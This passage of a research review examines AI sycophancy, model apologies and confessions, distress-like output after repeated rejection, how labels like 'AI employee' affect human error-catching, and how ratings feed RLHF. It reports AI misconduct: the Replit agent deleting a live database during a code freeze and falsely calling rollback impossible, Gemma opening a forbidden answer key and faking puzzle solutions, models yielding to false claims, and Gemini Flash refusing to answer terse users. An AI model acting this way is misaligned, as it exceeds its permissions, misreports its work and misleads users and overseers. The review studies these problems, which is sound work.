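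Neither model looks ideal, since Sonnet gave too much weight to users' unsupported claims and Opus treated them almost the same as a textbook. Prompts that told models to resist the user's opinions caused a similar problem by also making the models less likely to accept trustworthy sources.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give way because they treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. When they told models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer, the user's false belief still moved the models by about as much as before. A common alternative explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek the user's approval. That training could still be responsible, since it could have created a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

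Training a model not to give way can do more damage than prompting it not to. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Training it both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones worked better, though not on every set of questions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections.

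Ma and colleagues also found that how often models corrected their answers depended on who appeared to supply the evidence. Before any of this training, Gemma 3 4B corrected 60% of its wrong answers when the evidence came as a reference note, but 45% when the same text began "I think". The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Someone who has a source may therefore get better results by pasting it in than by restating it as an opinion.

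### An apology is not a diagnosis

A model that has made a mistake often apologises and explains what went wrong, but neither the apology nor the explanation is good evidence about the error. Apologies do not reliably indicate whether the model has changed its answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Claude 2 changed 57% of its answers but apologised in only 14% of conversations, while Cohere's Command-XL changed 15% and apologised in 43%. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in Lee's study, opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

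A model can also apologise for something that never happened. In an example from the blog AI Weirdness, a user told ChatGPT that it had advised appointing a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised.

In human writing, people often respond to blame by admitting fault, describing their state of mind and promising to do better, and the Assistant tends to do the same. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that chatbots may not be the kind of agent that can apologise.

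When a model confesses to a mistake, its account of what it did is easier to trust than its explanation of why. It can reread the commands it ran, so its account of them may be accurate, and a user can check it against the logs. But the reason it ran them depends on internal activity to which the model has limited access, so when asked for a reason, it writes a plausible one that may be wrong. People also tend to believe confessions because admitting fault usually harms the speaker, but a model doesn't lose a job or reputation by confessing.

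### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had run commands without permission and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100.

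In posts that LatestLY quotes, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The agent had mixed a true statement, a false one and one that nobody could check, in the same remorseful tone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The claim about recovery was wrong and made the damage sound worse than it was. Its claim that it panicked is the hardest to assess. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a "desperate" vector in Claude became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, so something similar might have happened in Replit's agent. But nobody has published measurements of the agent's internal activity during the incident, and a person in its position might well have written "I panicked" whatever the cause.

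Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and, as SFist (2025) reports, offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing code. These measures limit the damage the agent can do and would be sensible whether or not it had panicked.

The rollback button helped Lemkin more than the agent's confession did. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

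In *Do not yell at the language model*, software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Lemkin had asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. One possible reason, though speculative, is that the confession remains in the context. If the model then treats the Assistant as a careless character, it may be more likely to continue carelessly. A long apology also takes up time and attention that the user could use to check the logs.

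### Which apologies people prefer

People often like an apology that comes with an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user pointed it out. The mistakes were gender-stereotyped career advice, an invented research article and the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs. A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an empathic one expressed regret and sympathy, and an explanatory one described how the mistake came about.

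Participants generally preferred the explanatory apologies. But for the stereotyped advice they favoured the empathic one, which acknowledged the emotional harm, and for the invented article they had no clear preference. The researchers kept the repair the same across the apologies and made sure it always succeeded, whereas in real use a chatbot can give an attractive explanation and then get the answer wrong again. They also wrote the explanations themselves, so the results concern how an explanation comes across, not whether a model can produce a true one.

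### Distress-like output after repeated rejection

Some models go well beyond an ordinary apology. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave tasks to nine models from seven families and rejected their answers over several turns. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

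Gemma 27B reached that level in over 70% of conversations with eight turns, and Google's Gemini models also had elevated scores. Models from other families reached it in less than 1% of cases. One Gemma reply included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and others turned into incoherent capital letters and rows of crying faces. Neutral rejections such as "No, that's not right. Try again." were enough to produce these responses. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

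Post-training seems to explain much of the difference between model families. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo produced similar amounts of distress-like text before post-training, which increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm reply marked as better than a frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. The training was less effective at stopping frustration that had already built up. When the researchers had the retrained model continue an extremely frustrated reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

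Reassurance helped less than training did. When the researchers told the original Gemma that it was naturally calm and that a failed puzzle was still a win, its average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but about a tenth of its replies still scored 5 or more.

The output does not establish that Gemma suffers, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether it reflects internal states, role-play or learned patterns of text. Whatever its cause, such output can affect the model's work. For example, Gemini Flash told one simulated user that it would stop responding to messages that said only "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

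Repeated rejection may also make a model more likely to break rules. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after rejections and 49% after neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

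This is more relevant to ordinary users than the steering experiments, because the researchers used only messages that anyone could send. But after seven failed attempts, a model also has evidence that its approach isn't working, and so more reason to look for another way to get the answer, even if nothing like frustration is involved. Internal measures of frustration and desperation did predict which replies would lead to misbehaviour, but frustration visible in the text did not. Directly raising the desperation measure did not increase misbehaviour, although the researchers raised it only slightly. Visible frustration fell almost to zero after a single neutral message, although Gemma still reported more negative emotion when asked.

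### What helps in Claude.ai conversations

Shao and colleagues found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the Claude.ai conversations they studied. The model alone caused 38.6% of these cases and the user alone 19.4%. In the remaining 42.0%, problems on both sides compounded each other, as when a user gave too little detail and the model guessed wrong.

In 78.7% of conversations with friction, users actively tried to fix the problem, for example by supplying missing information or correcting the output. Some responses more often had a productive outcome, which the researchers defined as clarification, refinement or learning:

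- challenging the model's reasoning: 81.5%
- asking for a simpler output: 80.3%
- correcting a factual error: 76.8%

Rewording the same request tended to be less successful. The researchers counted vague complaints as passive because such complaints leave the model to work out what is wrong.

These figures fit the case for correcting models rather than blaming them, as does the earlier finding that calm corrections got more problems fixed than complaints with swearing. But the figures are only correlations. A user who can challenge a model's reasoning probably knows more about the subject and might have had a productive conversation anyway. Factual errors may also be easier to fix than misunderstandings about what the user wants. A language model assigned the outcome labels, which do not show whether the final answer was right. If a user "corrected" a true statement and Claude gave way, the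 conversation could still have counted as productive.

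## How human-like labels and manners change error-catching

A precise correction helps a model more than a complaint does, but people can only correct the errors they notice. The office worker caught the first wrong total and never looked at the second. How closely people look may depend on an AI system's name, job title, and manners, and on whether they think it has a mind. Experiments on these features have had mixed results, partly because "catching fewer errors" can mean different things.

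### Measuring how well people catch errors

Suppose a manager reviews a budget of 100 lines, 20 of which contain errors. The manager flags 30 lines, and 14 of them really are wrong. *Recall* is the share of the errors that a reviewer catches, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of the flags that are right, here 14 out of 30, or 47%. A reviewer could get perfect recall by flagging every line, or perfect precision by flagging only the most glaring mistake, so researchers often combine the two measures:

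F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The manager's F1 score is 0.56. A perfect reviewer would score 1.

These measures do not reveal why the manager missed six errors. Perhaps the wrong lines looked just like correct ones, or perhaps the manager had doubts and let them pass. *Signal detection theory* separates the two explanations. It assumes that every line gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks, and that the reviewer flags whatever looks worse than a certain threshold. If H is the share of errors that the reviewer flags and F is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags by mistake, then

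d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells errors from correct items, and is 0 for someone who flags at random. The *criterion*, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to call something an error.

The manager flagged 70% of the 20 errors and 20% of the 80 correct lines, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. Suppose the manager learns that a trusted colleague drafted the budget, gives the colleague the benefit of the doubt, and flags only 50% of the errors and 8.6% of the correct lines. Sensitivity (d′) is still 1.37, so the manager can tell errors from correct lines as well as before, but the criterion (c) has risen to 0.68 and the manager misses ten errors instead of six.

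F1 falls only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54, because the manager also raises about nine fewer false alarms, and precision rises from 47% to 59%. A reviewer who skims the budget would show a different pattern, because skimming provides less evidence about every line and so lowers d′. Checking precision can therefore help distinguish these two cases when recall falls in an experiment.

### The AI employee experiment

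Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm BCG ran the main experiment on job titles. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union, as Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. 31% of the managers said that AI already counts as a teammate or employee where they work, and 23% said that their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. One manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and people there ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

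The managers then had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Those in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets. Everyone within a field saw the same documents, but the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. They collected 813 usable responses.

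*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the label made no significant difference for managers as a whole. Their average F1 score was 48 with the tool label and 0.3 percentage points lower with the AI employee label. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3, which rules out a large average effect. The paper is a preliminary draft from March, so some figures may differ in later versions.

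The managers whose companies already list AI agents on their charts reacted differently. The table gives estimates for this subgroup.

| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Managers who asked for an extra review at a possible cost | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility the manager took, out of 100 points | 51 | 42 | 57 |
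| Responsibility the manager gave to the AI system, out of 100 points | 19 | 27 | 0 |

F1 was 7 points lower with the AI employee label than with the tool label, a 16% relative drop. The managers also asked for extra reviews more often, by 22 points, and shifted some responsibility for the documents from themselves to the AI.

Wiles explained the result with a spreadsheet comparison in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve made it. On this account, the name and title lead people to treat the task as supervising someone else's work rather than checking their own. The label would matter mainly in companies that have made it official, since managers elsewhere can dismiss "AI employee" as a figure of speech.

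Delegation alone does not explain the pattern, because managers in the subgroup caught more errors and asked for fewer extra reviews when they thought a human employee had written the drafts. The estimate for errors caught is uncertain. Managers seem to have treated the AI employee as neither a program whose output they had to check themselves nor a junior colleague they had to supervise.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

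The researchers could calculate F1 for 713 managers. If 23% of them worked at companies with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 160 people, or roughly 55 for each label. Small groups give unstable averages, and a significant result from a small group tends to overstate the true effect.

Wiles and colleagues plot their results with 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. The AI employee label lowered F1 by 8.4 points more at companies with charted agents than at others. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 15 points, and the 95% interval from just under 1 to 16. The label's additional effect at companies with charted agents could therefore be large or close to zero.

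Of the other results, the least certain is that managers shift responsibility to an AI employee, a finding that has attracted a lot of attention. The standard errors imply p ≈ 0.06 for the manager's own share of responsibility and p ≈ 0.07 for the AI's. They imply p ≈ 0.004 for the difference between the two kinds of company in requests for extra review, and p ≈ 0.03 for the difference in F1.

Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a newer version of the paper, notes that this subgroup comparison was not the main one the researchers had registered in advance. When an experiment finds no average effect, searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up a significant result in one of them. Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at this one. They also split the managers by how often they used AI, by company size and by whether they worked in technology.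 None of these splits produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result is about big or enthusiastic companies. But managers were not randomly assigned to employers, and those with AI agents on their org charts also tended to be less senior.

The descriptions of the three authors differed in more than job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently begun using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because six months on the team suggests a track record. But the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers did not check Alex's work less.

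The drop in precision suggests that the managers looked less closely. With the AI employee label, the subgroup's precision fell about 8 points from 70%, though this drop is less certain than the drop in recall. If the managers had only become more reluctant to flag errors, precision should have risen, as it did in the budget example. The researchers did not report d′, which would be hard to calculate for documents like these because it requires the share of correct items that people flagged, and a job description has no natural number of correct items.

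Coverage of the experiment has often left out that the result applies to managers at companies that list AI agents on their charts. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports 18% fewer errors found without mentioning this limit. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) likewise reports an effect on everyone who saw the label. Krass and HCAMag give the figure as 16%, and Heil gives 17%. The 16% is the relative fall in F1. The 18% probably refers to recall, which fell by 19% in the March draft (7.1 points from 37). The average manager in the experiment caught about as many errors with either AI label, so none of these figures describes the overall effect.

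### Extra reviews and responsibility

Matthew Kropp of BCG, who co-wrote the study, told Rogelberg that the extra reviews were "passing the buck". The managers may also have simply wanted a second opinion, as almost everyone does when asking carries no penalty. Under that condition, 98% of the control group asked for one. The researchers therefore gave managers who asked for a review three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and took away three if they had caught more than half.

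Under these rules, most managers would have gained by asking, because the average manager caught only about 40% of the errors. In the subgroup, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice about asking by around 17 percentage points. Managers who saw this label caught fewer errors but were better at recognising that someone else should check the work. This is less worrying than missing errors and signing off anyway.

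A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that each second reviewer catches 37% of whatever errors the first reviewer missed. With the tool label, first reviewers catch 37% of the errors and half of them ask for a second review, so the company catches

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 49%.

With the AI employee label, first reviewers catch 30% and 72% of them ask for a second review:

0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 49%.

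The company would catch the same share of errors but pay for 22 more reviews in every hundred cases. But the second reviewers might not be so careful, since they too would know that the work came from an AI employee and might assume that the first reviewer had already checked it. As Heil points out, the researchers did not observe later reviews, so the experiment does not show whether these make up for the weaker checking.

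A company can't discipline an AI employee or withhold its bonus, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Other people may not accept a manager's view that the AI is partly responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that pairing an employee with AI can lead people to hold the employee mainly responsible, even when this is unfair. Both findings could apply to the same manager, who might feel less responsible for a document because an AI employee drafted it, check it less carefully, and then take most of the blame when an error comes to light.

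### A polite chatbot that people doubted more

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite, although courtesy might be expected to put them at ease and lower their guard. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 had help from a polite version.

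The researchers prepared the chatbot's answers in advance, and each student received 21 right answers and nine false ones. The polite answers were the neutral ones reworded with phrases such as "with respect". Every false answer matched one of the four options, so the researchers could see when a student believed it. Students learned after each question whether they had got it right.

Students working alone got 39% of the questions right, compared with 68% for those with the neutral chatbot and 69% for those with the polite one. The polite group accepted fewer false answers than the neutral group and nearly as many right ones. Pak and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias with A′ and B″, alternatives to d′ and c that do not assume bell curves. A′ was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. B″ was 0.10 with the neutral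 chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one, so the polite group was more cautious about accepting answers. Both differences were statistically significant, and Pak and colleagues call them modest.

The effect may be larger than those figures imply. They rest on the polite group choosing the chatbot's right answer at a rate of 62% and its false answer at a rate of 20%. If these were shares of the right answers and the false answers, respectively, the group could have scored at most

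0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 67%,

but it scored 69%. The rates make more sense as shares of all 30 questions. In that case, 20% of 30 questions is six false answers accepted out of nine, and the neutral group's 25% is seven or eight out of nine. The table gives rough estimates of d′ and c on this basis, treating a rejected answer as a flagged error.

| Measure | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
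|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected (H) | 17% | 33% |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 9% | 11% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.17 | 0.82 |

On these estimates, students with the polite chatbot were about twice as sensitive to false answers and more willing to reject an answer. The estimates use group averages, so a calculation from each student's answers could give somewhat different values. Even with the polite chatbot, students believed two-thirds of the false answers.

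Whether politeness was the cause is less clear. The students rated the two chatbots about equally on trust and quality, but those who used the polite one found the task more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording attracted more attention. They acknowledge that it may have stood out only because students expected a chatbot to sound neutral, in which case the benefit would fade as students got used to it.

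Another possibility is that the rewriting changed the content. One question was about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. Only the polite version of the false answer included the remark that the supposed architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could take as a hint that the claim is doubtful. If other rewritten answers contained similar hints, students may have responded to those rather than to the courtesy.

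Earlier experiments on manners in automated systems also produced conflicting results. Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 flight-simulator study in which people performed about as well with polite but unreliable automation as with rude but reliable automation. In a 2023 study, however, people performed better with less polite automation when the system did more of the decision-making. One explanation was that an impolite system makes people less sure of themselves and so more willing to follow it. Following it would help when the system is right and do harm when it is wrong, so rudeness could look useful in an experiment where the system makes few errors.

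### Novices helped by a chatbot that agrees with them

Sycophancy is a greater danger than politeness to someone trying to find an error, because a polite chatbot can still tell users that they are wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs that sorted data into categories, such as people with high and low incomes, and each program had four planted faults. The students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

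Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each message, a separate model with access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and sent this to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot also had instructions to support the student's beliefs. Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those ideas.

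Bo and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

(student's F1 − original F1) / (best F1 − original F1).

F1 here measures how well the repaired program sorted the data, not how well the student reviewed the program. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied a lot between students, and some made their program worse.

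The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did less to raise their confidence in true statements relative to false ones. It made no significant difference to how many statements they judged correctly, so it seems to have affected students' confidence more than which statements they believed.

In interviews, 71% of the students said they had found no difference between the chatbots, and the students rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability. They had used both within 90 minutes, which gave them a better chance to compare than most users get.

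This experiment does not isolate the effect of vigilance, because the sycophantic chatbot also gave worse advice. When another model compared the chatbots' answers to questions that contained a misconception, it picked the sycophantic answer as more accurate 23% of the time and the other answer 68% of the time. A student who checked both chatbots equally carefully would still have done worse with the sycophantic one. Sycophancy probably also makes users check less carefully, since they have less reason to look again when an answer agrees with them. Researchers could measure this effect separately by giving every student the same wrong advice and varying only whether the student had already suggested it.

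### Belief in a mind

None of these experiments measured whether people thought the AI had a mind, a belief that could matter in its own right. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Jonathan Birch studied this belief in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). They asked 410 people to rate how capable a language model was of various mental states, including consciousness. The participants then made several decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice.

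People who thought the model more intelligent were more likely to take its advice. People who thought it more conscious were no more likely to do so, and those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to take its advice less. This fits the distinction between agency and experience, since believing that a model reasons well gives someone a reason to follow its advice in a way that believing it can feel sad does not.

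These are correlations, so they do not show that believing a model is intelligent makes people follow it. Good results from chatbots may lead people both to rate them as intelligent and to take their advice. Taking advice is also different from over-reliance, because it is sensible to follow a model that is usually right. To find out whether seeing a model as intelligent makes people miss its errors, researchers would need to measure how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they accept right advice, as Pak and colleagues did.

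In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 3,500 people in ten countries had open-ended conversations with a chatbot. More human-like design made people see the chatbot as more human-like, but its effect on trust varied by country. Features that increased reported trust in Brazil could reduce it in Japan.

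The participants judged how human the chatbot was more by how well the conversation flowed and whether it understood their point of view than by whether it might be conscious. A developer could therefore make a chatbot seem more human without changing what people believe about its inner life, and a warning that it has no feelings might do little to change how they treat it.

How much people say they trust a chatbot is a poor guide to how well they catch its errors. Pak's students trusted the polite and neutral chatbots about equally but believed more of the neutral one's false answers. Bo's students found both chatbots equally reliable, although the sycophantic one was misleading them.

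### Why people check agents, or don't

People increasingly review finished work from AI agents, which leaves them fewer chances to notice a mistake along the way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without checking it properly. How much the users checked depended on the stakes, their time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said they would not use AI output directly for important work. Another admitted to accepting lower quality when rushed.

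People also checked less after an AI had done well. One user examined an AI's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some people deliberately checked less, often reasonably, since checking everything would cancel out the time saved. Other lapses became apparent only when something went wrong. One user started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

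Users could be active in a conversation without checking the agent's work. Users described approving an agent's actions and telling it to fix problems while paying attention only to whether the final product worked. A record of such a session could contain a lot of human involvement even though there was very little oversight.

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

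Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave little warning of a miss. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time it took to repair the defect after finding it. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. When they felt they had checked more carefully than usual, they had generally spent longer and were more likely to have found the defect.

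A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Performance also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the true results of their earlier solutions. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

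The experiment varied the defects but not the agent's name, title or manners, so it offers no direct evidence on whether social framing adds to these influences. It does suggest that framing could work through them. A job title on an organisation chart may lower the personal stakes by making an error seem like someone else's problem. A description that implies intelligence or experience may raise confidence in the AI, and unusual politeness may attract attention. Framing might matter little to a reviewer who knew the agent's error rate and had to answer for the result.

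The evidence so far suggests that ordinary influences, such as reviewers' skill and time, affect error-catching more than human-like labels do. In the BCG experiment, the AI employee label had almost no average effect on error-catching, and a 7-point effect in the subgroup, with a wide margin of error. In the programming experiment, the catch rate rose by 24 points between the two halves and differed by 40 points between beginners and advanced programmers. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but a company worried about missed errors has more reason to look at its reviewers' skill and time than at how it labels its software.

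Researchers could test framing directly by presenting the same silent defects as the work of either a tool or an AI employee, while also varying the stakes and the time limit. This would take a much larger experiment than the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, which had 71 independent attempts in total. If the employee label cut the share of defects that people fix from 39% to 29%, researchers would need about 350 independent attempts with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

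## How social habits enter ratings and training data

An error that a reviewer misses can harm the work itself, and can do further harm if a developer takes the reviewer's approval as a sign that the answer was good. The office worker who clicked thumbs-up on an unchecked total left a record of such an approval. Whether the click affects a later model depends on whether the developer trains on such records and how much weight it gives them.

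### The reactions that developers collect

Software can log user reactions other than thumbs ratings and choices between paired answers. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Many just send another message, such as "thanks" or "that's wrong", which a program can use to estimate whether they were satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, also lists subtler signals, such as whether the user comes back the next day.

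Some developers have said which of these they use. OpenAI's April 2025 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says thumbs ratings help teach its models to apply the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI also tests new models on a small share of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta has trained test versions of its chatbot to earn hearts. Anthropic keeps thumbs ratings of Claude for research, among other things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central to post-training in general, but discusses training on Claude's thumbs ratings only as a possibility.

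Most answers get no rating. Han and colleagues report that users put a heart on about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages. At that rate, the 100,000 hearted messages in their training data would have come from roughly 100 million messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mainly from the people who give hearts and the subjects that attract them.

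### Praise and complaints in the next message

The user's next message is a more plentiful source of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later turns, more than half of the messages reacted to the previous reply. Most reactions were negative, with users rewording the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something missing. Praise was rare, which is consistent with Shao and colleagues classing 5.6% of Claude.ai conversations as polite.

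Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these requests and found users praising a model for not refusing an improper one. In one collection, users also praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that it wants to prevent.

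Software also has trouble recognising feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the messages in whole conversations into praise, complaint or neither, it agreed with human labels 55% of the time. They found that training a model towards praised replies and away from criticised ones could make it worse. When they used the content of the complaints to write better replies and trained on those, results improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

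An earlier paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), compared chatbots that chose their messages to produce different user reactions. The one that aimed for any reply wrote the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. The one that aimed for long and joyful replies wrote controversial messages 8.5% of the time, compared with 17% for the baseline. The user's tone can therefore be a useful signal, but each choice of signal had side effects.

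### A formula for quality and charm

The usual formula for paired choices has a single score for each answer. To see what social appeal does to that score, suppose that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

σ(q₁ − q₂ + λ(s₁ − s₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here q is the quality of an answer, s is its social appeal, such as warmth or flattery, and λ is the weight that raters give to appeal. Suppose answer 1 is better by one point. If raters ignore appeal, λ is 0 and the better answer wins σ(1) = 73% of choices. If its rival is two points more appealing and λ is 0.7, the better answer wins only

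σ(1 − 0.7 × 2) = σ(−0.4) = 40%.

A reward model fitted to these choices puts the worse answer 0.4 points ahead.

Random variation between raters does less damage. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point, and courtesy or mood adds 1.4 points to that lead for half of the raters and subtracts 1.4 points for the other half. The better answer then wins 92% of choices in the first half and 40% in the second, an average of 66%. Its lead in the fitted scores shrinks to about 0.66 points, but it stays ahead, and collecting more ratings makes that ranking more certain.

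When every rater leans towards the more charming answer, collecting more ratings makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If raters choose the better answer 40% of the time, the margin of error with 100 choices is about 10 percentage points, so the developer might still doubt the result. With 10,000 choices, the margin is about one point.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about raters' states. If raters' moods vary independently and their underlying judgement is stable, the effects resemble noise. If stressful working conditions push many raters in the same direction, the shift can remain after their ratings are averaged, and the reward model can learn it. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the shift, because they would have shifted together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis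 but do not claim that it explains any particular model's behaviour.

### How training enlarges a small lead

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers train a language model on a biased reward. Developers usually push the model towards high-scoring answers while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

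π_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)),

where π_old is the model's probability before this training, r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a model starts by agreeing with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and correcting it in 70%. Raters prefer the agreeing answers 60 to 40, so those answers score 0.4 points higher, as in the earlier example. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.4β). The model then agrees 39% of the time with β = 1, 76% with β = 5, and 96% with β = 10.

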